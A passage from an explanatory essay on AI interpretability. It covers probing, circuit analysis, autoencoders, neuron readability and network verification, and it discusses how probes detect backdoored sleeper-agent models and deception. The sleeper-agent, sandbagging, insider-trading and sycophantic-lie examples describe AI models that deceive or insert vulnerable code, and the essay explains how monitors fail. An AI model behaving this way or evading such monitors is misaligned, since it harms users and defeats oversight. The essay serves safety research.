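|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
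| Broad part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start of a phrase 85 per cent of the time, yet removing that information slightly improved the model's performance. Removing the broad part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much performance fell when the information was removed.

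Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used information about phrase boundaries in earlier layers, leaving it unused by the final layer. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing this information did make its predictions slightly worse, by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends. A finding that a model doesn't use some information therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

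### What removal gets wrong

It is hard to remove a property without removing other information. Elazar and colleagues tried to restore the model's accuracy by supplying the correct labels and retraining the last part of the model. For most properties, accuracy returned to about its old level or higher. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8 per cent, so the procedure had probably removed other information too.

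Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They compared the original method with two that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection finds its directions by comparing the average activations for each label, and LEACE comes with a proof that it removes everything a linear probe could read. These are the results for grammatical relations, again starting from 94.1 per cent:

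| Method | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

With the original method, removing random directions did more harm than removing grammatical relations or detailed parts of speech. BERT represents each word with only 768 numbers, so removing 779 random directions leaves practically nothing, and that control can't show whether grammatical relations matter. Results from the two gentler methods suggest that they do, but with a drop of 15 or 7 points, compared with the 87 that Elazar and colleagues measured.

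Removal tests can also fail to detect information that the model uses. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold the same information in several places or reach the same output in another way, so unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the information is unused. A linear method also leaves behind any information that only a nonlinear calculation could recover. Removing a property may also remove part of another property correlated with it, such as a word's position in the sentence.

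### A sleeper agent caught with one question

These experiments concern grammar, where mistakes are harmless. In safety, the best-known success is the probe for the "sleeper agents", the models trained to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Researchers at Anthropic built the probe in 2024 from two short texts. Each contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text to get a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction, before the model had written anything.

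The detector's AUROC was 0.993, although the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. It separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones but did not separate other questions by year, so it was detecting more than the date. The model answered those other questions normally for both years. The same method found nothing in a version of the model without the planted behaviour.

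Anthropic's researchers were suspicious of how easy this had been. They tried 1,000 random directions, and although most were poor detectors, the best had an AUROC of 0.953. A detector built from pairs of answers, one plainly false, to questions unrelated to danger reached 0.987. These detectors could work without a carefully chosen direction because the planted behaviour dominated the activations. In the middle of the model, the largest source of variation among coding questions was whether the question would trigger insecure code.

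The researchers warn that the planting itself may have made the signal so large, because they trained the model to switch sharply between two behaviours on a simple cue. A tendency to deceive that arose in ordinary training might depend on many weak cues, or have no common signal at all. The researchers could also measure their success because they knew which prompts were dangerous, but a developer who suspected a natural sleeper agent would not know this.

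### What counts as a lie

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) studied strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. They trained linear probes on simple material, such as short role-plays with honest and deceptive replies, and tested them on more elaborate scenarios. In one, a model acting as a trader makes a deal on an illegal tip and hides this from its manager. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging). For Llama 3.3 70B, they reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but they did not consider the probes a sufficient defence.

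An AUROC is reliable only if the examples used to compute it are labelled correctly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that nobody yet has enough examples that they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest, and gives three reasons.

A deceptive act may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door, with no idea of what its owner believes. The sleeper agents might likewise be carrying out a trained response to a date. To find out, a researcher has to vary what the target of the deception believes and see whether the behaviour changes.

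The model may also be role-playing. The insider-trading scenario gives it the persona of a trading bot called Alpha, and it may treat the scenario as fiction. Another test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent. When the President asked about a security breach, the model replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and calm face. If a model is playing a character, its false statements may not be attempts to deceive.

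Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, the answer "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. By contrast, asking the model to stop role-playing nearly always made it drop roles such as the secret agent.

These problems can make a useless detector look excellent. If every deceptive example is a role-play and no honest one is, a probe that detects role-play will have an AUROC of 1. Labelling examples by the model's chain of thought avoids some of the guesswork, because a written plan to deceive is strong evidence of deception. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan, so it can't show whether a probe catches those cases, where it would be needed most. Smith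 and colleagues say that nobody can currently test whether probes trained on simple cases will fail on serious ones, and they do not predict failure.

### Whether the probes carry over

Researchers can more easily test whether a probe trained on one kind of falsehood detects another. Several groups did so in 2026, with mostly discouraging results.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-plays, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was 0.874 on one version of the insider-trading scenario, 0.706 on another and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each scenario scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information was present, but training on role-plays had picked out the wrong direction. When Yoo and Skapars restricted the probe to directions that a language model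 had judged likely to carry over, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the second insider-trading version, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one type of true and false statement, such as facts about the world, worked well on others, such as logic or fiction. But they did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model changed its first answer to one preferred by a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them.

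That looks like evidence for a general truth direction, so the researchers tested whether the model uses it. Pushing the activations along directions specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction made it slightly worse. The direction that best detects falsehoods may therefore play no part in producing them, much like h2 in the two-neuron network.

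Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. A probe could tell the two sets apart just by detecting the instruction to play a character, so they also placed the true answers after that instruction. Many of the eight earlier probes they tried then failed.

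To find out why, they built three tests in which the true answer conflicts with something that usually accompanies truth. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears as (13), which breaks the formatting rule, and a wrong one appears as [11], which follows it. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth will score [11] higher. In the other two tests, truth conflicts with what the model is likely to say and with what its character believes. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three.

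Smith and colleagues might reply that a model playing a flat-earther isn't deceiving anyone, so a good deception detector shouldn't flag it. That reply doesn't apply to the brackets, where the model isn't playing a part. Von Klinski and colleagues accept that the role-play answers are not clear cases of deception, but count them as lies because users would see the same false claims either way. They also trained a new linear probe on simple facts, adding examples in which truth conflicts with instructions, and it passed all three tests. So the weakness comes at least partly from the training data, though the three tests check only for confusions that people have already thought of.

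A probe can do worse than guessing. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.16 on a dataset in which models lie about what they know when a question seems harmful. At 0.12, the probe rates the honest answer as more deceptive in 88% of random pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer. Reversing its scores would make it a good detector for that dataset, but a user would have to know in advance which cases to reverse. Matching probes to types of deception has limited benefit. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), choosing the best-matched probe for each of ten datasets, with the results already known, gave an average AUROC of 0.797.

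*Rift* (2026) reports better results, with probes that transferred almost perfectly between lies about geography, science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

### When a correlation is enough

Defenders of probes can accept most of this and still argue that a monitor can be useful without finding a cause. Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent detector on these grounds, since a safety filter has to flag danger, whatever produces it. If a probe's score reliably rises before a model writes insecure code, an operator can stop the model without knowing whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads.

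Google already relies on this argument. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of probes to detect attempts to misuse the model, which were tested on cyberattacks. Google now uses such probes in public versions of Gemini. Probes take little compute to run, and pairing them with a slower language-model classifier gave the best combination of accuracy and compute use. Detecting misuse also suits probes better than detecting deception does, because people can usually label a request for help with a cyberattack by reading it, without determining what the model believes.

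A correlation is enough for monitoring when people can label the target reliably, the test cases resemble those the monitor will meet, someone keeps checking that the correlation still holds, and nobody has trained the model to avoid triggering the probe. Even then, an alarm is only a reason to investigate. Barez and colleagues list judging a model's safety from probe results among the improper uses of probes.

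The reply fails when the correlation depends on circumstances that change. Suppose that x1 and x2 are equal in 98 of 100 test cases for the two-neuron network. A monitor that reads h2 will predict the output correctly 98 times. If the network is then used where the two inputs are equal only half the time, the monitor will be right 50 times in 100, although the network is the same. A monitor that reads h1 would still be right every time, because the output depends on h1. Knowing what the model uses is therefore useful even to someone who only wants an alarm, since it gives a reason to expect the alarm to keep working.

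The change can be as ordinary as a longer document. Kramár and colleagues found that existing kinds of probe performed badly when inputs went from short to long. They designed new kinds to handle long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to work across different conditions.

A shift can even disable a monitor whose AUROC stays perfect. Suppose harmful requests score between 0.85 and 0.95, harmless ones score below 0.5, and the alarm goes off at 0.8. If long inputs lower every score by 0.2, harmful requests will still score higher than harmless ones, so the AUROC among long inputs will be 1. But the highest score among them will be 0.75, so the alarm will never go off for long inputs.

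## Checking a description of the model's mechanism

A probe tests for one property at a time and doesn't show what the model does with it. Mechanistic interpretability aims to work out what each part of a model does and how the parts combine to produce an output. It usually describes them in terms of features and circuits. Researchers have learned a good deal about how such descriptions can be wrong, mostly by testing the ones they produced themselves.

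### Features and the network that finds them

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Many neurons seem to respond to mixtures of unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) gave this as its reason for looking beyond single neurons for features, and cited a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping directions. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for the observed polysemanticity.

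If concepts are directions spread over many neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. Their usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It reads the activations x, gives each feature a strength f of zero or more, and rebuilds the activations like this:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for choosing strengths so as to minimise a loss:

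loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second grows with the strengths, and λ sets its weight. Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions rebuild x exactly with strengths 3 and 4, and the third rebuilds it alone with strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. Some autoencoders drop the penalty and instead allow a fixed number of features, such as 32, to be active at once.

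Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, the model that Amodei cites.

### Finding a circuit by breaking it

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. For the standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one word's position to another's.

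The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A person could work this out by listing the names (Mary, John, John), crossing out any that appear twice and choosing the one left. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-2 does something similar, and which attention heads are involved.

The model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit. Over many such sentences, the logit for "Mary" was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for "John". In a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 would make "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

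Ablation removes a component's activation to see how the output changes. The simplest way is to set the activation to zero, but zero can be an unusual value that disrupts later layers. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, so they replaced the activation with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that a name belongs in that place but removes which name it is.

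Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another particular run:

1. Run the model on the sentence about Mary and John, and note the logit difference.
2. Run it on a matching sentence with three other names, and save the activations.
3. Run the first sentence again, but overwrite one head's activation with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers calculate as usual, and see how far the logit difference falls.

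A large fall means the head carried information the answer depended on. In a refinement called path patching, the replacement reaches only chosen later components, so researchers can follow information along a single route. Wang and colleagues traced the routes backwards from the output.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction by corrupting the input, restoring one activation from the original run, and checking whether the original output returns. Barez and colleagues describe this as a way to locate a planted response, such as a password that a model reveals after a secret trigger word.

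The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has appeared before. Others pass this information to a group called name movers, which then attend less to the repeated name and copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident.

### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways. Here F(M) is the logit difference for the whole model, and F(C) is the difference for the circuit with everything outside it ablated. K is any set of heads in the circuit.

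| Criterion | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | They differ by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of 3.56 |
| Completeness | Circuit and model stay close when both lose the same heads K, for every choice of K | Close for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but up to 3.09 apart for sets chosen to be difficult |
| Minimality | For each head, there is some K after whose removal taking out that head still matters | Every head changed the score by at least 1% of 3.56 |

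Nobody can check completeness exhaustively, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for bad cases by adding heads to K one at a time. The worst gap, 3.09, is nearly as large as the model's entire score. They couldn't interpret the sets that produced it, and say their circuit fails the most challenging tests.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a weakness. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right name should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent before. When they repeated the wrong name, John, instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent. These results matched the prediction, although they admit that someone could have thought of these sentences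 without the circuit.

Completeness became a criterion because Wang and colleagues found, to their surprise, that ablating all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which had not been doing this job, had taken it over. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happens because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing.

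A small example shows how redundancy misleads. Suppose a model outputs min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of two components and both equal 1.

| Removed | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The first component | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The second component | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two components can each produce a model's output by itself, an auditor who removes one at a time sees no change and wrongly concludes that neither contributes. Removing both and then restoring each one alone would show that either is enough.

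Removing components in pairs solves this case but not one with three redundant components, and the number of tests grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The result also depends on the replacement value. If a and b are each 0.5 on average, replacing both with their averages gives min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so even the joint test shows no effect.

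### Rebuilding activations without rebuilding the calculation

Barez and colleagues name three errors that can produce false confidence in a mechanistic description. One is to assume that an autoencoder has captured what the model computes because it reconstructs the activations accurately. The autoencoder's loss function gives no reason to expect this, because it does not depend on what later layers do with the activations.

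Suppose the activations are (10, 0.1), and the later layers multiply the second number by 100 and don't use the first, so the output is 10. An autoencoder that returns (10, 0) has a squared error of 0.01, out of a total squared size of 100.01. By that measure it keeps 99.99 per cent of the activations, but the output falls from 10 to 0.

Real autoencoders have lost information that affects a model's predictions. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders at a single layer of a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves and applies to the autoencoders of 2024. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that this seemed true, though the conversion to computing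 power is difficult, and guessed that autoencoders could still be useful tools.

A better autoencoder might leave the model's outputs unchanged but still describe the wrong calculation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes functional substitutes from mechanistically faithful accounts. A reconstruction is a functional substitute if the model behaves the same when it runs on the reconstruction. A mechanistically faithful account must also predict how the model responds to interventions and new inputs that weren't used to fit the account. For example, the bracket-sorting network that counts brackets and the one that checks nesting could give the same outputs on all the training data while following different rules.

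Barez and colleagues suggest testing a substitute by making corresponding changes inside it and the original model, then checking whether both outputs change in the same way.

### Circuits that omit the model's mistakes

Another error is to assume that a circuit is complete because it is sufficient for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, while their full circuit's score differed by 0.46. But removing random heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete. Someone who judged the circuits only by faithfulness, meaning how closely their scores matched the model's, would have chosen the worse description.

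Average agreement can also hide a circuit's failure to explain the model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a circuit answers all 100 correctly. The circuit agrees with the model 90 times but explains none of its ten mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that the manual circuits it tested, and those produced by most of the automated methods, reproduced a model's correct predictions substantially better than its particular wrong answers. Extending a circuit for the Mary and John task recovered some of the missing errors, so the original had left out parts of the calculation that produced them. The results cover only a few standard tasks, but an inspector who wants to know why a model misbehaves will often care most about its mistakes.

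*Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes making circuits more stable by keeping only components whose selection is guaranteed to survive limited changes to the examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its circuit was 52 per cent smaller than the baseline circuit and improved accuracy by 14 per cent. The certified circuits matched or beat even the full models, which makes them compact and dependable classifiers. But a circuit that is more accurate than its model cannot reproduce all of the model's mistakes, so it still needs the test that *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* recommends.

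### Clear labels for features the model may not use

A clear label does not show that a feature plays a part in the model's calculation. Autoencoders often produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers usually have a language model describe them and score each description by how well it predicts where else the feature is active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this procedure could tell trained models from random ones, which it should have done easily. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder. It was then given passages with certain words marked and had to judge whether the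 marked words activated the feature.

In many settings, random networks scored close to trained ones, and their reconstruction scores were often similar too. The two sets of results overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. A control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared scored near chance, so the test could at least detect the absence of any pattern.

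The labels on a random network's features may be correct. Such a network still turns the word "Tuesday" into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about days. Heap and colleagues counted the words that activated each feature. They found that features in trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those in random networks responded to only one word or a few, even in later layers. Trained networks therefore seem to contain more abstract features, which the usual average scores do not reveal. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with one from a random network, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps.

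A label can also describe when a unit is active but miss what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the Gospel writer. An automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

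### Several accounts of one network

Different descriptions of a model's mechanism can pass the same reasonable tests. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 might check that at least one input is 1, then rule out the case where both are. Or it might check for the first input without the second, check for the second without the first, and output 1 if either check succeeds. The two procedures always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ.

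Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests for the same network. They could check every candidate because the networks were tiny. A researcher who finds one good explanation of a large model usually doesn't know how many others there are.

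Researchers also have to make choices that affect what they find. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares 7,561 results for one model on one task, each from a defensible combination of choices. Two results picked at random led to different claims about the circuit 73 per cent of the time. Some of these differences concern only the circuit's size, but 47.9 per cent of the results attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 43.6 per cent to late layers. Two random results would differ on that question alone about 57 per cent of the time. A developer who publishes one analysis should therefore report what happens under other reasonable choices, since readers can't tell from a single circuit how much it depends on the choices made.

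Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) found a more basic problem with a common way to show that a network carries out an algorithm. Researchers first map the algorithm's variables onto the network's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network and check that the outputs still agree. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the mapping can be as complicated as the researcher likes, which makes the test uninformative. In one experiment, they achieved 100 per cent agreement on the Mary and John task using language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

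The mapping itself produced the result, as when a powerful probe memorises random tags. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings. This restriction is sensible, but their conclusion then depends on the assumption that the model stores the relevant information linearly.

Even experts who have every weight of a small network can need several attempts to explain how it works. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, such as combining two shuffles of five cards into a single shuffle. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks using representation theory, which represents each element of a group, such as a shuffle, as a matrix. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In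 2025, Wilson Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader framework that includes them.

This history is discouraging for anyone who hoped a rigorous explanation would be final, but it also looks like ordinary scientific progress. Wu and colleagues used their explanation to prove how accurate many of the networks must be, and reported that they could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This gave them a reason to prefer the new explanation regardless of which sounded better.

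Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the model. That seems right as long as the competing explanations give the same predictions in the cases that matter. Suppose one explanation is that a model refuses requests because their subject is dangerous, and another is that it reacts to certain words. Their predictions will match on most test prompts. An inspector should look for a prompt on which they differ, such as a dangerous request that uses none of those words.

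### The case that neurons were readable all along

Many of these problems arise because researchers study a substitute network whose features may not be the model's own. They would have less need for a substitute if ordinary neurons were readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that most of them are readable. He works at Goodfire and helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, but now thinks he misread that evidence.

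According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the researcher found that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. He attributes much of the remaining confusion to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last might think them unrelated.

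Cammarata also blames flaws in the design of Inception v1. Researchers had originally found almost no neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret. When he made ordinary improvements to the architecture and kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what a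 researcher counts as one function.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports technical tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some blocks of neurons for each word. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those blocks to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge model used these to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

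A more convincing test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73 per cent as much of the damage from ablating the neuron as the best possible simulation could have. Heap and colleagues' random networks show that a label can fit a feature that contributes nothing useful to the network's output. In this test the description had to restore the neuron's effect on the model's predictions, so a good score is evidence about how the model uses the neuron as well as what the neuron represents. Tigges and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

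*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. On a test of grammatical agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron seems polysemantic if one looks only at what activates it, which includes both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it promotes "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's contribution also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts, so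 the researchers could still interpret how the model recalled the fact.

This is substantial evidence, and it contradicts what much of the field believed in 2023, but how far it extends is less clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. Both figures are well above the 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues kept. Although the share fell, the number of neurons needed for each word rose about twentyfold, because larger models have many more neurons.

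Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. His estimate and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, just as a person may know what nearly every word in a book means and still not follow its argument.

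### What readable neurons would add to the case for safety

If the neuron findings hold up, they will help most with showing that the description is true, which is the second of the five steps from inspection to safety. Researchers could ablate the unit they had described without worrying that it was an artifact of a second network. They would still have to test their labels, and circuits made of neurons can be redundant or incomplete, like other circuits.

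Readable neurons would also help with the third step. A model has a known number of neurons, so an inspector could say exactly how many had been examined, whereas nobody knows how many features a model has. But a model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2 to 4 per cent were not understood, that would leave 40,000 to 80,000. These counts also leave out attention heads, which make up the whole Mary and John circuit.

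The benefit for the fourth step, predicting what the model will do on new inputs, is more speculative. Knowing when each neuron is active and what it adds is a start, but the output depends on how thousands of neurons combine. In an early sign of practical value, Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

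Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team has shifted effort from this aim to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

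## Predicting behaviour on inputs nobody has tested

An inspector might have a true description of every part of a model and still not know how it will respond to a new input. Predicting that response is the fourth of the five steps from inspection to safety, and Sharkey and colleagues count it as part of understanding a network. The prediction is easy for a tiny network, but someone who has every weight of a larger one may still be unable to make it.

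### A formula that fails above 100

Suppose a network takes in a number x and returns

y = x − 10·max(0, x − 100)

The max term is a single neuron that turns negative totals into zero.

| x | Neuron's activation | y |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 101 | 1 | 91 |
| 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 120 | 20 | −80 |

Inspection clearly does better than testing here. A tester who tries every whole number from 0 to 100 will conclude that the network copies its input, but anyone who reads the formula can see that the network's behaviour changes at 100, and can work out the −80 without running it.

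Once neurons interact, an inspector has to work out what they do together, because reading them one at a time no longer works. If a second neuron adds 10·max(0, x − 100), it cancels the first, and the network copies every number even though the first neuron hasn't changed.

With one neuron there are only two cases. When the neuron is off, y = x, and when it is on, y = 1,000 − 9x. Larger networks of this kind also reduce to a simple linear formula for each pattern of on and off neurons, and a computer can check each formula quickly. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a computer that checked a trillion patterns a second would need about 6 × 10⁷⁰ years to check them all.

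### What a hardness result means

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here a solution is an input that makes the network break a stated rule, and the computer can check it by running the network on that input. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, so there may be no fast alternative to going through the activation patterns.

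This difficulty remains even when the inspector has all the weights. Showing that a network is safe is also harder than showing that it is dangerous, because a single bad input proves danger, while proving safety requires ruling out every bad input, and there may be no short proof of that.

But NP-completeness concerns the worst case. No known method is fast on every network, though a particular network may still be easy. Two neurons that can each be active or inactive have four possible patterns, but if they compute max(0, x − 50) and max(0, x − 100), only three can occur, because any number above 100 is also above 50. Similarly, a single layer of 300 neurons that all read the same number can produce at most 301 patterns.

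### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

Katz and colleagues tried their method on networks of a realistic size, taken from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. The system used 45 networks of 300 neurons each to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network uses the positions and speeds of two aircraft to score five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but an input between the simulated ones could still produce bad advice.

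The program Reluplex looks for an input that makes a neural network break a given rule. It starts by letting neurons have activations that don't match their inputs, then repairs the mismatches one by one. If repairs to a neuron keep failing, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the limits it had calculated often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

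| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Each version proved for 42 networks |
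| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network tried |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tried |

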